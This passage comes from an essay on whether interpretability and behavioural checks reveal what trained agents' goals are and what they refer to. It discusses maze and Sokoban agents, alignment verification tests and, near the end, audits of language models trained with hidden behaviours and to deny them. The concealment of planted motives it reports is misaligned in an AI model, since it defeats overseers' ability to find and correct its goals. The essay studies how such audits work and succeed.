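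The team replied that by "motivation" they meant the whole chain of computation that draws the mouse to a target. Channel 55 is part of that chain, so changing it changes the motivation. They added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look motivational on their own. The cheese-tracking channels also seem to feed into different computations. Edits to channel 88 had much the same effect as edits to channel 55, but edits to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. The team therefore thought that each channel activates the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions.

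The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler operations, but doubted that changing an agent's beliefs would reliably control it, because a smarter agent could respond to the same belief with many different plans. The team agreed.

The case for calling channel 55 a belief seems stronger. Its activations follow the cheese, and the mouse treats a false location much as it treats a real one, which it also sometimes ignores. However, beliefs normally serve more than one purpose. Someone who knows where the cheese is can use the knowledge to fetch it, avoid it or hide it from a rival. This mouse only ever used the cheese's location to go there. Channel 55 may therefore register a place and prompt the mouse to approach it, without a separate goal state. If so, there may be no answer to whether channel 55 is a belief or a goal.

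Three experiments would help to settle the matter.

| Experiment | If channel 55 is a belief | If channel 55 is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare mazes where the mouse takes the cheese with mazes where it passes the cheese by | The channel marks the cheese equally strongly in both | The channel marks the cheese more weakly when the mouse passes it by |
| Train a mouse that loses points for cheese in mazes with red walls, then mark a false location in one of those mazes | The mouse avoids the marked location | The mouse goes to the marked location |
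| Train a mouse to fetch either cheese or a gem, depending on a signal, then mark a false cheese location when the signal is for the gem | The mouse still goes to the gem | The mouse goes to the marked location |

The first experiment needs no new training, but a weak signal would be ambiguous, because the mouse might not have seen the cheese well. The other two are more decisive because they give the cheese's location a second use. But they would require new networks, which might separate beliefs from goals even if the original mouse does not.

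Researchers could also look for a state that changes how strongly the mouse pursues cheese without changing where the cheese appears to be. The team at first hoped the cheese vector would be such a state.

This dispute is about role. Both sides take it for granted that the channel is about cheese and not, say, about anything yellow.

A later study, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examined an agent that collects several objects. Strongly negative activations marked the regions that interested the agent, and they rose toward zero as it collected the objects there. No channel specialized in one type of target, but adding the same amount to every activation in a channel could completely redirect the agent. This edit is harder to describe as a false belief about where something is, because a uniform change doesn't single out a location. But the edit might have changed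 which objects the agent registered as already collected, so the result doesn't settle whether the channel is a goal.

### Channel 121 and the way up

A follow-up study examined the last layer of channels before the network calculates the mouse's move. It first compared activations in two mazes that differed by a single wall. The route to the cheese started with a step up in one maze and a step to the right in the other. Channel 121 showed one of the largest differences. When the researcher rotated the two mazes, the channel's total activation was about 36 whenever the route led up and no more than about 10 when it led in any other direction.

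In random mazes with the cheese in the training region, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up when the total was above 30. This no longer held when the cheese was elsewhere. The mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the channel was strongly active at a fork, but it usually did not find the cheese. The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel indicated the way to it, which matches the behavioral statistics from Mini and colleagues.

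Channel 73 behaved in the same way for steps to the right. The table covers forks where it was strongly active.

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |
| Way to the cheese is right | 98% | 33% |

In the other 67% of the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the way to the corner was to the right. Part of the difference between the columns may come from the mazes themselves, because forks tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region.

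To test whether channel 121 was causing the upward moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so a push upward should usually hurt its performance. With the channel zeroed, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. Zeroing the channel turned failure into success in 15.7% of the mazes and success into failure in 3.5%.

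This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, but it does not show that the mouse had become more interested in cheese. Weakening the push would probably have made the mouse worse at finding cheese near the top of a maze.

### The same role with a different correlate

The network's weights were the same in both columns of the table, so any given image would have produced the same activation in channel 73, and that activation would have had the same effect on the mouse's next move. The channel therefore kept its whole role, both what activates it and what it causes. Only the mazes differed. In training, the features that activated the channel coincided with cheese to the right, but after the researchers moved the cheese, those features mostly coincided with the corner being to the right.

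This is similar to Twin Earth, but with one network in two environments instead of two people who grew up apart. The mouse resembles a man from Earth who wakes up on Twin Earth, looks at a lake and thinks "water". The lake contains XYZ, but it seems natural to say that he is still thinking about H2O and has made a mistake. Similarly, a change in what accompanies channel 73 doesn't have to change what the channel refers to.

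Whether the channel is mistaken depends on how we interpret it. If learning gave it the content "the cheese is to the right", as Dretske's theory might imply, it was true in 98% of the training-like cases and false in two-thirds of the other cases. If its content was always "the way to a cheese-like or corner-like place is to the right", it may never have been wrong. It could also be a command, "go right", which has the direction of fit of a desire and so can't be false. The mouse obeyed it 98% of the time in both kinds of maze.

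The command interpretation fits the channel's position, just before the network produces a move. But the network would produce the same command to go right on the way to either the cheese or the corner, so the command is not a goal of reaching either one. Channel 55 marks a possible destination partway through the network, and channels 73 and 121 push the mouse in particular directions near the end. Whatever makes the mouse favor one destination over the other should lie between channel 55 and the later two, and neither study found it.

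The follow-up study proposes that many components respond to different features of the maze, some pushing the mouse toward the cheese and others toward the corner. The last layers add up these pushes, and the mouse goes where the total push is strongest. In one maze, setting 16 of the most important channels to zero had a large effect, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. If this picture is right, the mouse's preference for a destination lies in how its weights balance these pushes, and no activation represents it.

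Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found that a maze network was biased toward the top right corner and had features that detect walls and pathways. Such features would help a mouse reach any destination, so they do not help explain the bias.

### Planning in Sokoban agents

Later work has produced a much more complete account of a different agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead.

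Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network already represented much of what the agent was going to do.

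Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to build these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace any that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vectors the probes had learned to the network's activations, to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and to point it toward the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the longer route in 98.8% of cases for edits to its own planned path and 80.6% for edits to a box's planned path. With random vectors of about the same size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

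These edits changed how the agent reached its goal without changing the goal. Unlike the mouse, which ended up somewhere new, the edited agent still got the boxes onto the targets, though by a worse route. This is good evidence that the agent can pursue a fixed end by different means, which is part of what we would expect of a goal's role.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed how a similar network builds its plans. The paper identified 59 "path channels", most of which stand for a direction of movement. A high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction when it gets there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps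 reduced the proportion of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The gap is partly because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a fall of 41.3%.

Changing the path channels that represent box movements altered the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to probes also relying on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

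They then read the planning procedure from the network's weights:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short stretches of path next to them.
2. Other filters extend each stretch one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target, and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along a path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
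4. Where two paths compete for a square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The explanation was good enough to guide changes to the network. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the activations in the path channels work like a *value function*, an estimate of how good each move is, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. This estimate differs from the training reward, which included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The activations don't encode the length of a path. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to its target first, and they used this fact to make it take the longer of two paths. They conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that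 pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning.

The evidence for planning is very strong, but the work isolates a plan and a way of making plans, not a separate goal state. Eight of the network's channels mainly represent where the targets, the boxes and the agent are. Editing them to represent a target on an empty square might well make the agent push a box there. As with channel 55, the question would then be whether the edit had given the agent a new goal or a false belief about where the targets are.

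One could reply that the goal is in the weights. The filters that start paths at targets treat a target as a place where boxes should go, and since this role never changes, the agent needs no activation to represent it. In Chalmers's terms, the goal would be a standing attitude. This interpretation is reasonable, and it suggests a better experiment than editing the activations. Researchers could change the filters so that backward paths start from another object, such as a colored floor tile, and leave the rest of the network alone. If the agent then planned efficient routes to the tiles while still registering where the targets were, the edit would have changed its goal without changing its beliefs or its ability to plan.

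Even this would not settle what the original goal refers to, because in training the squares that looked like targets were always the ones that earned a reward.

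## Which factor a verification test constrains

Before deploying an agent, designers want to verify that it pursues the intended objective. Any check they run will rule out some accounts of the agent's goal but not others. The table covers five checks that researchers ran on the coin agent and two mice. The "corner mouse" trained with the cheese always in the corner, and the "region mouse" trained with it anywhere in a 5-by-5 region. An account survives a check if it fits the result. The last column assumes for now that a goal is about whatever the agent is disposed to bring about, given that it recognizes the object and has no fixed false belief about where the object is.

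| Check and result | Roles that survive | Referents that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training: high for all three agents | A goal state, a habit, or a goal combined with a fixed belief about where the object is | Coin, end wall or moving right; cheese or corner |
| Moving the object: the coin agent runs past the coin, and the corner mouse goes to the corner | The same, except for a state that steers the agent to the object wherever it is | End wall or moving right; corner of the maze or upper right of the screen |
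| Making the end wall permeable: the coin agent runs through it | The same, except for a state that stops the agent at the wall | Moving right, or touching the wall on the way |
| Decoding the goal's location: channel 55 follows the cheese in the region mouse | A goal, a belief, or a record that the network never uses | Cheese, or anything that looks like it |
| Editing the circuit: the region mouse often goes to the marked place | A goal or a belief | Cheese, or anything that looks like it |

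A good training score doesn't determine either the role or the reference of an agent's goals. It rules out goals that would have earned a lower score, such as reaching the left-hand end of the level, but not the worrying ones.

A shifted test narrows the referent only among the alternatives that it separates, so the experimenters needed the permeable wall to tell whether the agent's goal was the end wall or moving right. If they had moved the coin and put a copy of the end wall next to it, an agent that stopped there could have been pursuing either the coin or the wall.

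Both tests also narrowed the possible roles in the middle column. A state that steers toward coins wherever they appear has a different role from one that ignores them, and the agent's behavior was enough to rule out the first role. This is a problem for the simple mapping, on which behavior reveals reference and internals reveal role. Behavior is direct evidence about role, but it is evidence about reference only if we assume that an agent's present dispositions determine what its goal is about. On Papineau's teleological theory, the coin agent's goal was about coins from the first row onward because coins earned the reward, and nothing in the later rows could change that.

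The circuit evidence mainly constrains the goal's role. Decoding left open whether the network used the cheese's location, and editing showed that it did. The edit did not narrow the possible referents, because it showed only what the network does with a signal. Researchers had linked that signal to cheese by moving the cheese and observing that the signal followed it.

Turner's corner vector is only an apparent exception. Turner added the vector in a larger maze, where the corner of the maze no longer coincided with a certain place on the screen, and the result suggested that one target was the place on the screen, not the corner. The edit was informative about reference because Turner combined it with a shifted environment.

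The rows can't be combined into a diagnosis of one agent because they don't all describe the same agent. The corner mouse ignored the cheese, while the region mouse usually found it. To use all five checks, a team would have to run them on the network it planned to deploy.

### Two pairs of robots

Most of these checks would miss some differences between agents. Suppose two teams each build a wheeled robot with a camera and train it to fetch a yellow wedge from a maze. One team uses cheese, and the other uses wax models that look exactly like cheese on camera. The robots start with the same weights and receive the same images and rewards, so training produces identical networks.

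Both robots score perfectly in training and follow the wedges when they move. A probe for the wedge's location is the same classifier for both robots, though one team labels its output "cheese" and the other labels it "wax". Edits to the circuits also have the same effects. Putting cheese and wax side by side would not help, because neither robot can tell them apart. To distinguish this pair, someone has to look outside the robots, by cutting into a wedge or checking what the teams bought.

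On a causal or historical theory of reference, one robot's goal is about cheese and the other's is about wax. On a theory based only on dispositions, both goals may be about yellow wedges, in which case the checks haven't missed any difference in reference. This case resembles that of the two teams, one rewarding the coin and the other the wall, in levels where the agent reached both at once. The only evidence of a difference between those teams was in the training records, but the robots' surroundings differ as well, so an inspector without the records could still discover the difference.

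The second pair of robots trains with real cheese. One has learned to find it by color and the other by shape. Neither their training reward nor moving the cheese distinguishes them, but painting the cheese red does, because only the shape robot still fetches it. Suppressing the activations that respond to yellow would also work, since it would disable only the color robot. A probe might not help, because the shape robot's network may also carry information about color without using it.

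These robots differ in role, and one of the checks that reveals this is behavioral. It is less clear whether they also differ in reference. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, discusses Fodor's objection about Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from an early age. Her thoughts lacked the usual connections to sights and sounds, yet she and a sighted person could mean the same thing by "Water tastes great". Fodor explains this by saying that both have concepts of the same thing. Block points out that a two-factor theory can give the same explanation by appealing to the reference factor.

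By the same reasoning, both robots want cheese but recognize it in different ways. But if the color robot also fetched lemons, we would have to decide whether it mistook them for cheese or wanted yellow things all along. This is the disjunction problem again, and knowing that the robots use different cues does not solve it.

### Whether role fixes reference

The wax robot shows that a complete account of an agent's circuits could leave its referent open. Block accepts this, but holds that role still determines a *function from context to referent*. The word "I" is the simplest example. Two people who each say "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion in one sense, although each is talking about a different person. They share the rule that "I" refers to whoever says it. The rule together with the speaker gives the referent:

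$$\text{referent} = f_{\text{role}}(\text{context}).$$

Block extends this idea to names and, more cautiously, to words such as "water". For the first pair of robots, the function would give cheese in one maze and wax in the other.

The context has to include the past, because a man from Earth who wakes up on Twin Earth is still thinking about H2O. The philosopher Stephen White therefore distinguished the context in which someone acquires a concept from the context in which they use it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the man stayed for many years, it seems his thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing.

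It is unclear what a robot's goal would refer to in the same position. Suppose the cheese robot spends ten years fetching wax with its weights fixed. Unlike a person who moves to Twin Earth, it learns nothing from its new surroundings. If a change of reference requires new learning, the robot's goal is still about cheese. If years of contact are enough, its goal is now about wax, and an audit from its first year is now wrong about the referent, even though all its findings about the circuits are still correct.

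Block argues that a word's role determines which theory of reference is true of it, and that theory then gives a referent for each context. In *Twin Pleas*, Toribio (1997) objects that role, on this account, merely selects a theory of reference. Toribio wants to know how a thinker's abilities to tell things apart connect the thinker to a particular thing in its surroundings, which Block's function does not address.

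The objection seems stronger for trained agents than for people. To show that role selects a theory of reference, Block cites how we would react to imagined discoveries like the one about Moses. A robot that outputs only wheel movements has no such reactions, so its role may fit several theories equally well, each giving a different function from contexts to referents. For the cheese robot, everything in the circuits would be consistent with both a historical theory and a dispositional one.

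### What keeps the factors together

If role and reference are separate, a sentence's role might be paired with unrelated truth conditions. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked in 1992 what rules out a sentence that we use in inference exactly like "Water is greenish" but whose truth depends only on whether 3 is prime. Block replies that nothing in his approach restricts which roles go with which truth conditions. He thinks this is no special problem for two-factor theories, because anyone who accepts that sentences have a role and truth conditions can ask the same question.

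Fodor had made a related objection in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He took the two-factor theory to imply that each factor gives a thought its own truth condition. The twin's thought "water is wet" would get the truth condition that XYZ is wet from its causal connections, and that water is wet from its role, which it shares with our thought. These truth conditions are incompatible. Fodor added that nothing in the theory would prevent a thought from getting "dogs are animals" from its causal connections and "grass is purple" from its role.

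Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, replies that this is a caricature. In Block's theory, the two factors jointly determine content, and neither is a complete content by itself. In Colin McGinn's theory, content is an ordered pair of a truth condition and a conceptual role, and only the reference factor supplies the truth condition. The twin's thought therefore has only one truth condition, because its role doesn't supply a second one that could conflict with it.

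Senor also argues that the theory Fodor describes would be worse than Fodor thinks. If the two factors always gave the same truth condition, one of them would be redundant. If they gave different ones, a belief might be true when either condition held, and then a traveler who looked at XYZ and thought "That's water" would be right. Or a belief might be true only when both held, which would make some beliefs false when they should be true.

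Senor's reply removes the contradiction but does not explain what keeps role and reference together, which is the more important problem for verification. Training linked the coin agent's circuits to coins, but the link held only while coins were at the right-hand end.

A finding about role is therefore useful to a designer only together with facts about where the agent will work. Suppose a firm verifies every circuit in the cheese robot and then sends copies to a building full of wax wedges. Its findings about the circuits would still be true, but its customers would get wax instead of cheese.

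Knowing the reference would not determine the role either. Senor recounts Fodor's example of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. A log that recorded only the referents of Oedipus's goals would list marrying the same woman as something he both wanted and did not want. We also could not use it to predict how he would react to learning who she was. Similarly, if a log listed "cheese" for both the color robot and the shape robot, we could not tell from it that only one of them will fetch cheese painted red.

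### Certifying an agent with a finite test

Checks can also aim directly at the question designers care about, which is whether an agent will behave acceptably. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something like a driving test, in which a small number of questions would certify an agent in all the situations it might meet. They call a policy $\pi$ aligned with a human's reward function $R$ if, from every state $s$, it does almost as well by that function as the best possible policy:

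$$V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi}_{R}(s) \le \varepsilon.$$

The agent may have a different reward function from the human's, provided that pursuing it gives good results by the human's standard.

Their exact tests rely on two assumptions. The agent always chooses what is best by its own reward function, and both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known *features*. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as whether the mouse has reached the cheese. If $\Phi_{\text{right}}$ lists the total of each feature that follows from a choice the human would approve, and $\Phi_{\text{wrong}}$ lists the totals that follow from a worse one, an agent with weights $w'$ prefers the approved choice if

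$$w' \cdot (\Phi_{\text{right}} - \Phi_{\text{wrong}}) > 0.$$

Every choice the agent might face gives an inequality of this kind. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so an examiner needs to test only the few that don't.

Suppose a mouse gives weight $c$ to eating cheese, weight $t$ to each step it takes, and no weight to anything else. Walking $d$ steps to the cheese is worth $c + dt$, and staying put is worth 0. The designers value the cheese at 10.5 and each step at $-1$, so they want the mouse to go to the cheese if it is at most 10 steps away and stay put otherwise. There are forty mazes, one for each distance from 1 to 40 steps.

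The examiner tests the mouse in just two of them. If it goes for the cheese at 10 steps and stays put at 11, then

$$c + 10t > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad c + 11t < 0.$$

Together these imply that $t$ is negative, so the mouse prefers to walk less. A mouse that will walk 10 steps for cheese will then also walk any shorter distance, and one that won't walk 11 won't walk any farther, so two answers are enough to verify the mouse's choices in all forty mazes. The examiner still doesn't know the exact weights, because getting the cheese might matter to the mouse anywhere from 10 to 11 times as much as avoiding a step, but the difference would not affect any of these choices.

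This depends on the assumption about features. Block recalls a puzzle of Saul Kripke's that shows what could happen without it. Someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5 may have added wrong, or they may have answered correctly because by "+" they mean a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers except that one. An arithmetic exam that left out 57 + 65 could not show which function someone means. Similarly, a mouse could pass the test at 10 and 11 steps and do something bizarre at 23. The examiner can ignore this possibility only because no weighted sum of cheese and steps would produce that behavior.

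The features also have to be the right ones. Suppose the cheese was in the corner of all forty mazes, and let $k$ be the value the mouse puts on reaching the corner. The two answers then show only that $c + k$ is between 10 and 11 times the cost of a step. A mouse that doesn't value cheese but values the corner at 10.5 times that cost passes both tests.

An examiner who thinks of the corner can detect this mouse with two more questions. The examiner closes off the corner, puts the cheese elsewhere, and tests the mouse again at 10 and 11 steps. If the mouse gives the approved answers, $c$ is also between 10 and 11 times the cost of a step, so the corner's value to the mouse, whether positive or negative, must be smaller than the cost of one step.

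A mouse that wants yellow things would pass all four tests, because the cheese was yellow every time. The examiner could add yellowness to the list of features and test it with yellow objects that aren't cheese, but only if the examiner thought of yellowness first. The guarantee also doesn't cover a mouse whose goal is "cheese if near, otherwise corner", because that goal is not a weighted sum of the listed features.

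The examiner who chooses the features therefore assumes that the question of reference is largely settled. The test measures how much the mouse values the first feature, and the examiner has already decided that it is cheese. A test to certify the wax robot would use the same two questions and produce the same numbers, with "wax" in place of "cheese".

Brown, Schneider and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Like Amin and Singh's results on identifying rewards, this result gives the examiner great power over the environments but does not supply a missing feature. Brown, Schneider and colleagues also study heuristic tests for agents that reveal only their choices of action. These tests are more practical but provide less certainty.

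### Whether safety needs reference at all

On a *deflationary* view, designers only need an agent to behave correctly, and once it does, it doesn't matter what its goal refers to. The definition of alignment from Brown, Schneider and colleagues fits this view well because it includes the human's reward function and the agent's policy but not what the agent's goal refers to.

One argument for the view comes from the debate over narrow content. To compare what two things can do, we have to put them in the same circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an astronaut on the Moon who easily lifts a 100-kilogram weight that someone on Earth can't. This doesn't show that the astronaut is stronger, because gravity is weaker on the Moon. Compared in the same circumstances, exact duplicates have the same causal powers. The cheese robot and the wax robot would do the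 same things in any given maze, so if one is dangerous there, the other is too.

Rapaport (2002), in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, reaches a similar conclusion about understanding language. Rapaport argues that a thinker has access only to its own representations of things, not to the things its words denote. From the thinker's point of view, then, a correspondence between words and the world can't explain how it understands anything. Rapaport holds that when observers say what the thinker's word is about, they are matching that word to a concept of their own. If the same is true of goals, then when we say "the robot wants cheese", we are matching a state of the robot to our concept of cheese, and an auditor has no further fact about reference to discover.

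These arguments are convincing about the robots' movements, but safety depends on what those movements cause. The two robots turn their wheels in the same way, but only one delivers cheese. Designers who want cheese must therefore know something about the robot's surroundings to judge whether its behavior is correct. A deflationist can accept this and reply that facts about the surroundings are enough, without any claim about what the robot's goal refers to.

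Untested situations are a harder problem for the deflationary view. A record of correct behavior in a thousand mazes is consistent with any behavior in the next one, so predicting what the agent will do there requires a hypothesis that goes beyond the record. The most useful hypotheses are usually about something the agent pursues. In the forty mazes, the examiner could predict 38 answers from the other two by assuming that the mouse was weighing cheese against steps.

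Senor observes that some psychological laws apply to people with quite different desires and beliefs, which makes them useful. For example, if you want P and believe you won't get it unless Q, then, other things being equal, you will do what you can to bring about Q. But this law does not predict any particular action until we replace P and Q with something specific.

The deflationist's best answer is that a complete description of the circuits would also predict the agent's actions. That is true in principle, since anyone with a copy of the network can show it a new image and see what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to such a description for a Sokoban agent, understanding its planning circuits well enough to make it take the longer of two routes. But designers often don't know which images an agent will meet, and for most networks nobody has a description that good.

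A hypothesis about the referent is useful when designers lack that description. Block's observer could guess Fred's route without knowing what Fred called the square. Similarly, someone who knows only that both robots in the second pair fetch cheese can predict where each will go in a new maze. The prediction is reliable only while the cheese keeps the appearance by which the robots recognize it, and it fails if someone paints the cheese red. A designer who relies on the prediction should therefore find out what that appearance is.

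Reference may also help to explain why an agent succeeds. Toribio argues that we need truth, and therefore reference, to explain why actions based on a thinker's representations generally work. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, Cummins (1992) makes a related point about building artificial minds. Cummins thinks that conceptual role gives a plausible account of a representation's *target*, roughly what the system is trying to represent on a given occasion, but that representing the target well is a separate matter and is "the secret of good performance". The cheese robot's wheel movements bring it to the cheese because its internal map puts the cheese where it really is, and a description of the circuits that left out the maze could not explain this.

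The deflationary view is more plausible when it is directed at reference fixed by an agent's reward history. To predict what an agent with fixed weights will do, designers need to know what it is now disposed to pursue, and its reward history can mislead them. Papineau's theory implies that the coin agent's goal is about coins. A designer who relied on that conclusion would expect the agent to go back for a missed coin, but it keeps running right.

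## What audits of language models show about their goals

Researchers could list most of the coin agent's plausible goals before they tested it. Nobody can do that for a large language model, which might be pursuing almost anything that people can describe, so an auditor has to think of possible goals as well as test them. The auditor's job is easier in one respect, because language models use words that people already use and the auditor can ask a model what it is trying to do.

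### Searching for a planted behavior

To measure how well audits work, researchers need models whose hidden tendencies they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or acting on a secret geopolitical loyalty.

Half of the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which an AI system called PRISM-4 behaved this way. The researchers then told every model that it was PRISM-4. The models often admitted to their behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it.

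The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with its target and write the target's general instructions, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one other tool at a time. At the end, it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them described the planted behavior. The table shows some of the results.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Audits that found the behavior |
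|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that chose the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor with fixed starting scenarios | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

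The three best tools did not use the target model's internals. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat alone, so their advantage probably came from the helper's wider range of prompts.

The choice of situations also affected which behaviors the auditor found. Petri's scenarios mostly gave the target opportunities for sabotage. With Petri's conversations, the auditor found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but a concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. An audit's scenarios, like a maze, can separate only some pairs of goals.

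Tools that read or changed activations helped a little with some of the models trained on documents and hardly at all with those trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor, who rarely used it, couldn't tell which evidence mattered, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The researchers who found channel 55 in the mouse had less trouble forming a hypothesis because they were already looking for a representation of the cheese.

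The audits counted a verbal description of the model as correct if it matched the behavior the researchers had planted. This standard is based on the model's training history, and it may be too coarse to capture what the model is now disposed to do. For example, if the conversations used to teach opposition to AI regulation never mentioned any other kind of regulation, the model might have learned to oppose regulation in general. An auditor who guessed "opposes AI regulation" would be marked right, and would have to ask the model about regulating banks or food safety to discover the broader opposition. The audits also didn't test for the flexibility that distinguishes a goal from a habit, and a behavior such as flattery could easily be a habit.

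The belief confound applies here too. A model that has learned from documents how PRISM-4 behaves, and then reads that it is PRISM-4, may flatter users because of a belief that PRISM-4 does so, even if it has no goal of pleasing them. A simple test would be to tell the model that it is some other system and see whether it still flatters users.

The document-trained models were also much easier to audit. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training a model on descriptions of a behavior makes it easier to audit than training it on demonstrations alone. If so, a high success rate may partly measure how easily an auditor can get a model to reproduce descriptions from its training.

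### One motive behind many behaviors

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder auditing game. The target is a version of the company's own Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have a hidden motive. The model puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips, breaks coding conventions and has dozens of other odd habits. The auditor wins only by finding the single motive behind all of them. This game comes closer to testing for a goal, because a state that affects both recipes and code has to combine with what the model knows about each.

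In earlier experiments with the game, some interpretability tools helped auditors win by letting them trace the odd behavior to the training data that caused it. On a teleological theory, that data is the right place to look for what the motive refers to. But a developer who suspects a model has a bad motive may find no such data, because it is rare or because no particular data is responsible. Anthropic therefore tested whether auditors could win without the data. Auditors with a new tool that turns activations into text found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

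The new tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a short text. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the text and tries to recover the activation:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; V(h) = \text{text} \;\longrightarrow\; R(\text{text}) = \hat{h}.$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the text indicated that the model was planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit" before it reached that word.

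Unlike a probe, this tool needs no labels, so nobody has to think of a candidate such as "rabbit" in advance. That is progress on the problem of missing candidates, although the auditors still lost at least 85% of their games.

The texts can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that training does not explicitly reward the texts for being faithful or even interpretable. They found that the texts still became more informative during training. One text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a conversation that did not contain it. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the conversation, but can't check a statement about the model's motives that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

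### What a description of an activation refers to

Suppose the text for some activation is "wants the code to be correct". In English, these words refer to correct code, but the model might instead want code that a certain engineer would approve. If correct code and approved code always coincided in the text used to train the autoencoder, the reconstructor could recover the activation equally well from "correct" or "approved", so its score would not favor either word. The labels for the cheese probe and the corner probe had the same problem.

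Using copies of the model adds another risk. If the model has learned to use "correct" for whatever the engineer would approve, both copies start with that usage, and the reconstruction could be perfect even if every human reader misunderstood the text.

An intervention might show whether the difference between "correct" and "approved" affects the model's behavior. Researchers could change "correct" to "approved" in the text, convert the new text into an activation, and insert it while the model reviews code with a fault the engineer would miss. If the model accepts the code with this activation but rejects it with the activation for "correct", the two descriptions correspond to different roles.

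Even a perfect autoencoder would not reveal some differences in reference. If people on Twin Earth had written exactly the same texts as people on Earth and trained an identical model on them, the two models would have the same activations, and the autoencoder would produce the same descriptions. Readers would supply the reference themselves, taking "water" in a description to mean H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

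For a language model, unlike the coin agent, human usage may fill this gap. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. On this view, "water" refers to H2O in the output of a model trained on Earth. But they argue that novel reference, where a model seems to refer to something new, poses a separate challenge. A model's goal could present a similar difficulty, because the model may pursue something that human language has no ready word for, just as it has none for "whatever is bright in the green channel".

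In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject inherited meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. They also reject the externalist reply that we can assume models defer to human usage.

An auditor can use the texts without settling this dispute, since they can help predict behavior whether or not the model means anything by them. Even if a model's words inherit their meaning, what it writes about its goals could be false. When a model writes that it wants to help, "help" may well refer to helping, but the state that drives its behavior may be about something else, which the model never mentions. The models in *AuditBench* learned to leave their planted behaviors out of their answers while writing in ordinary English.

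### Preferences between described outcomes

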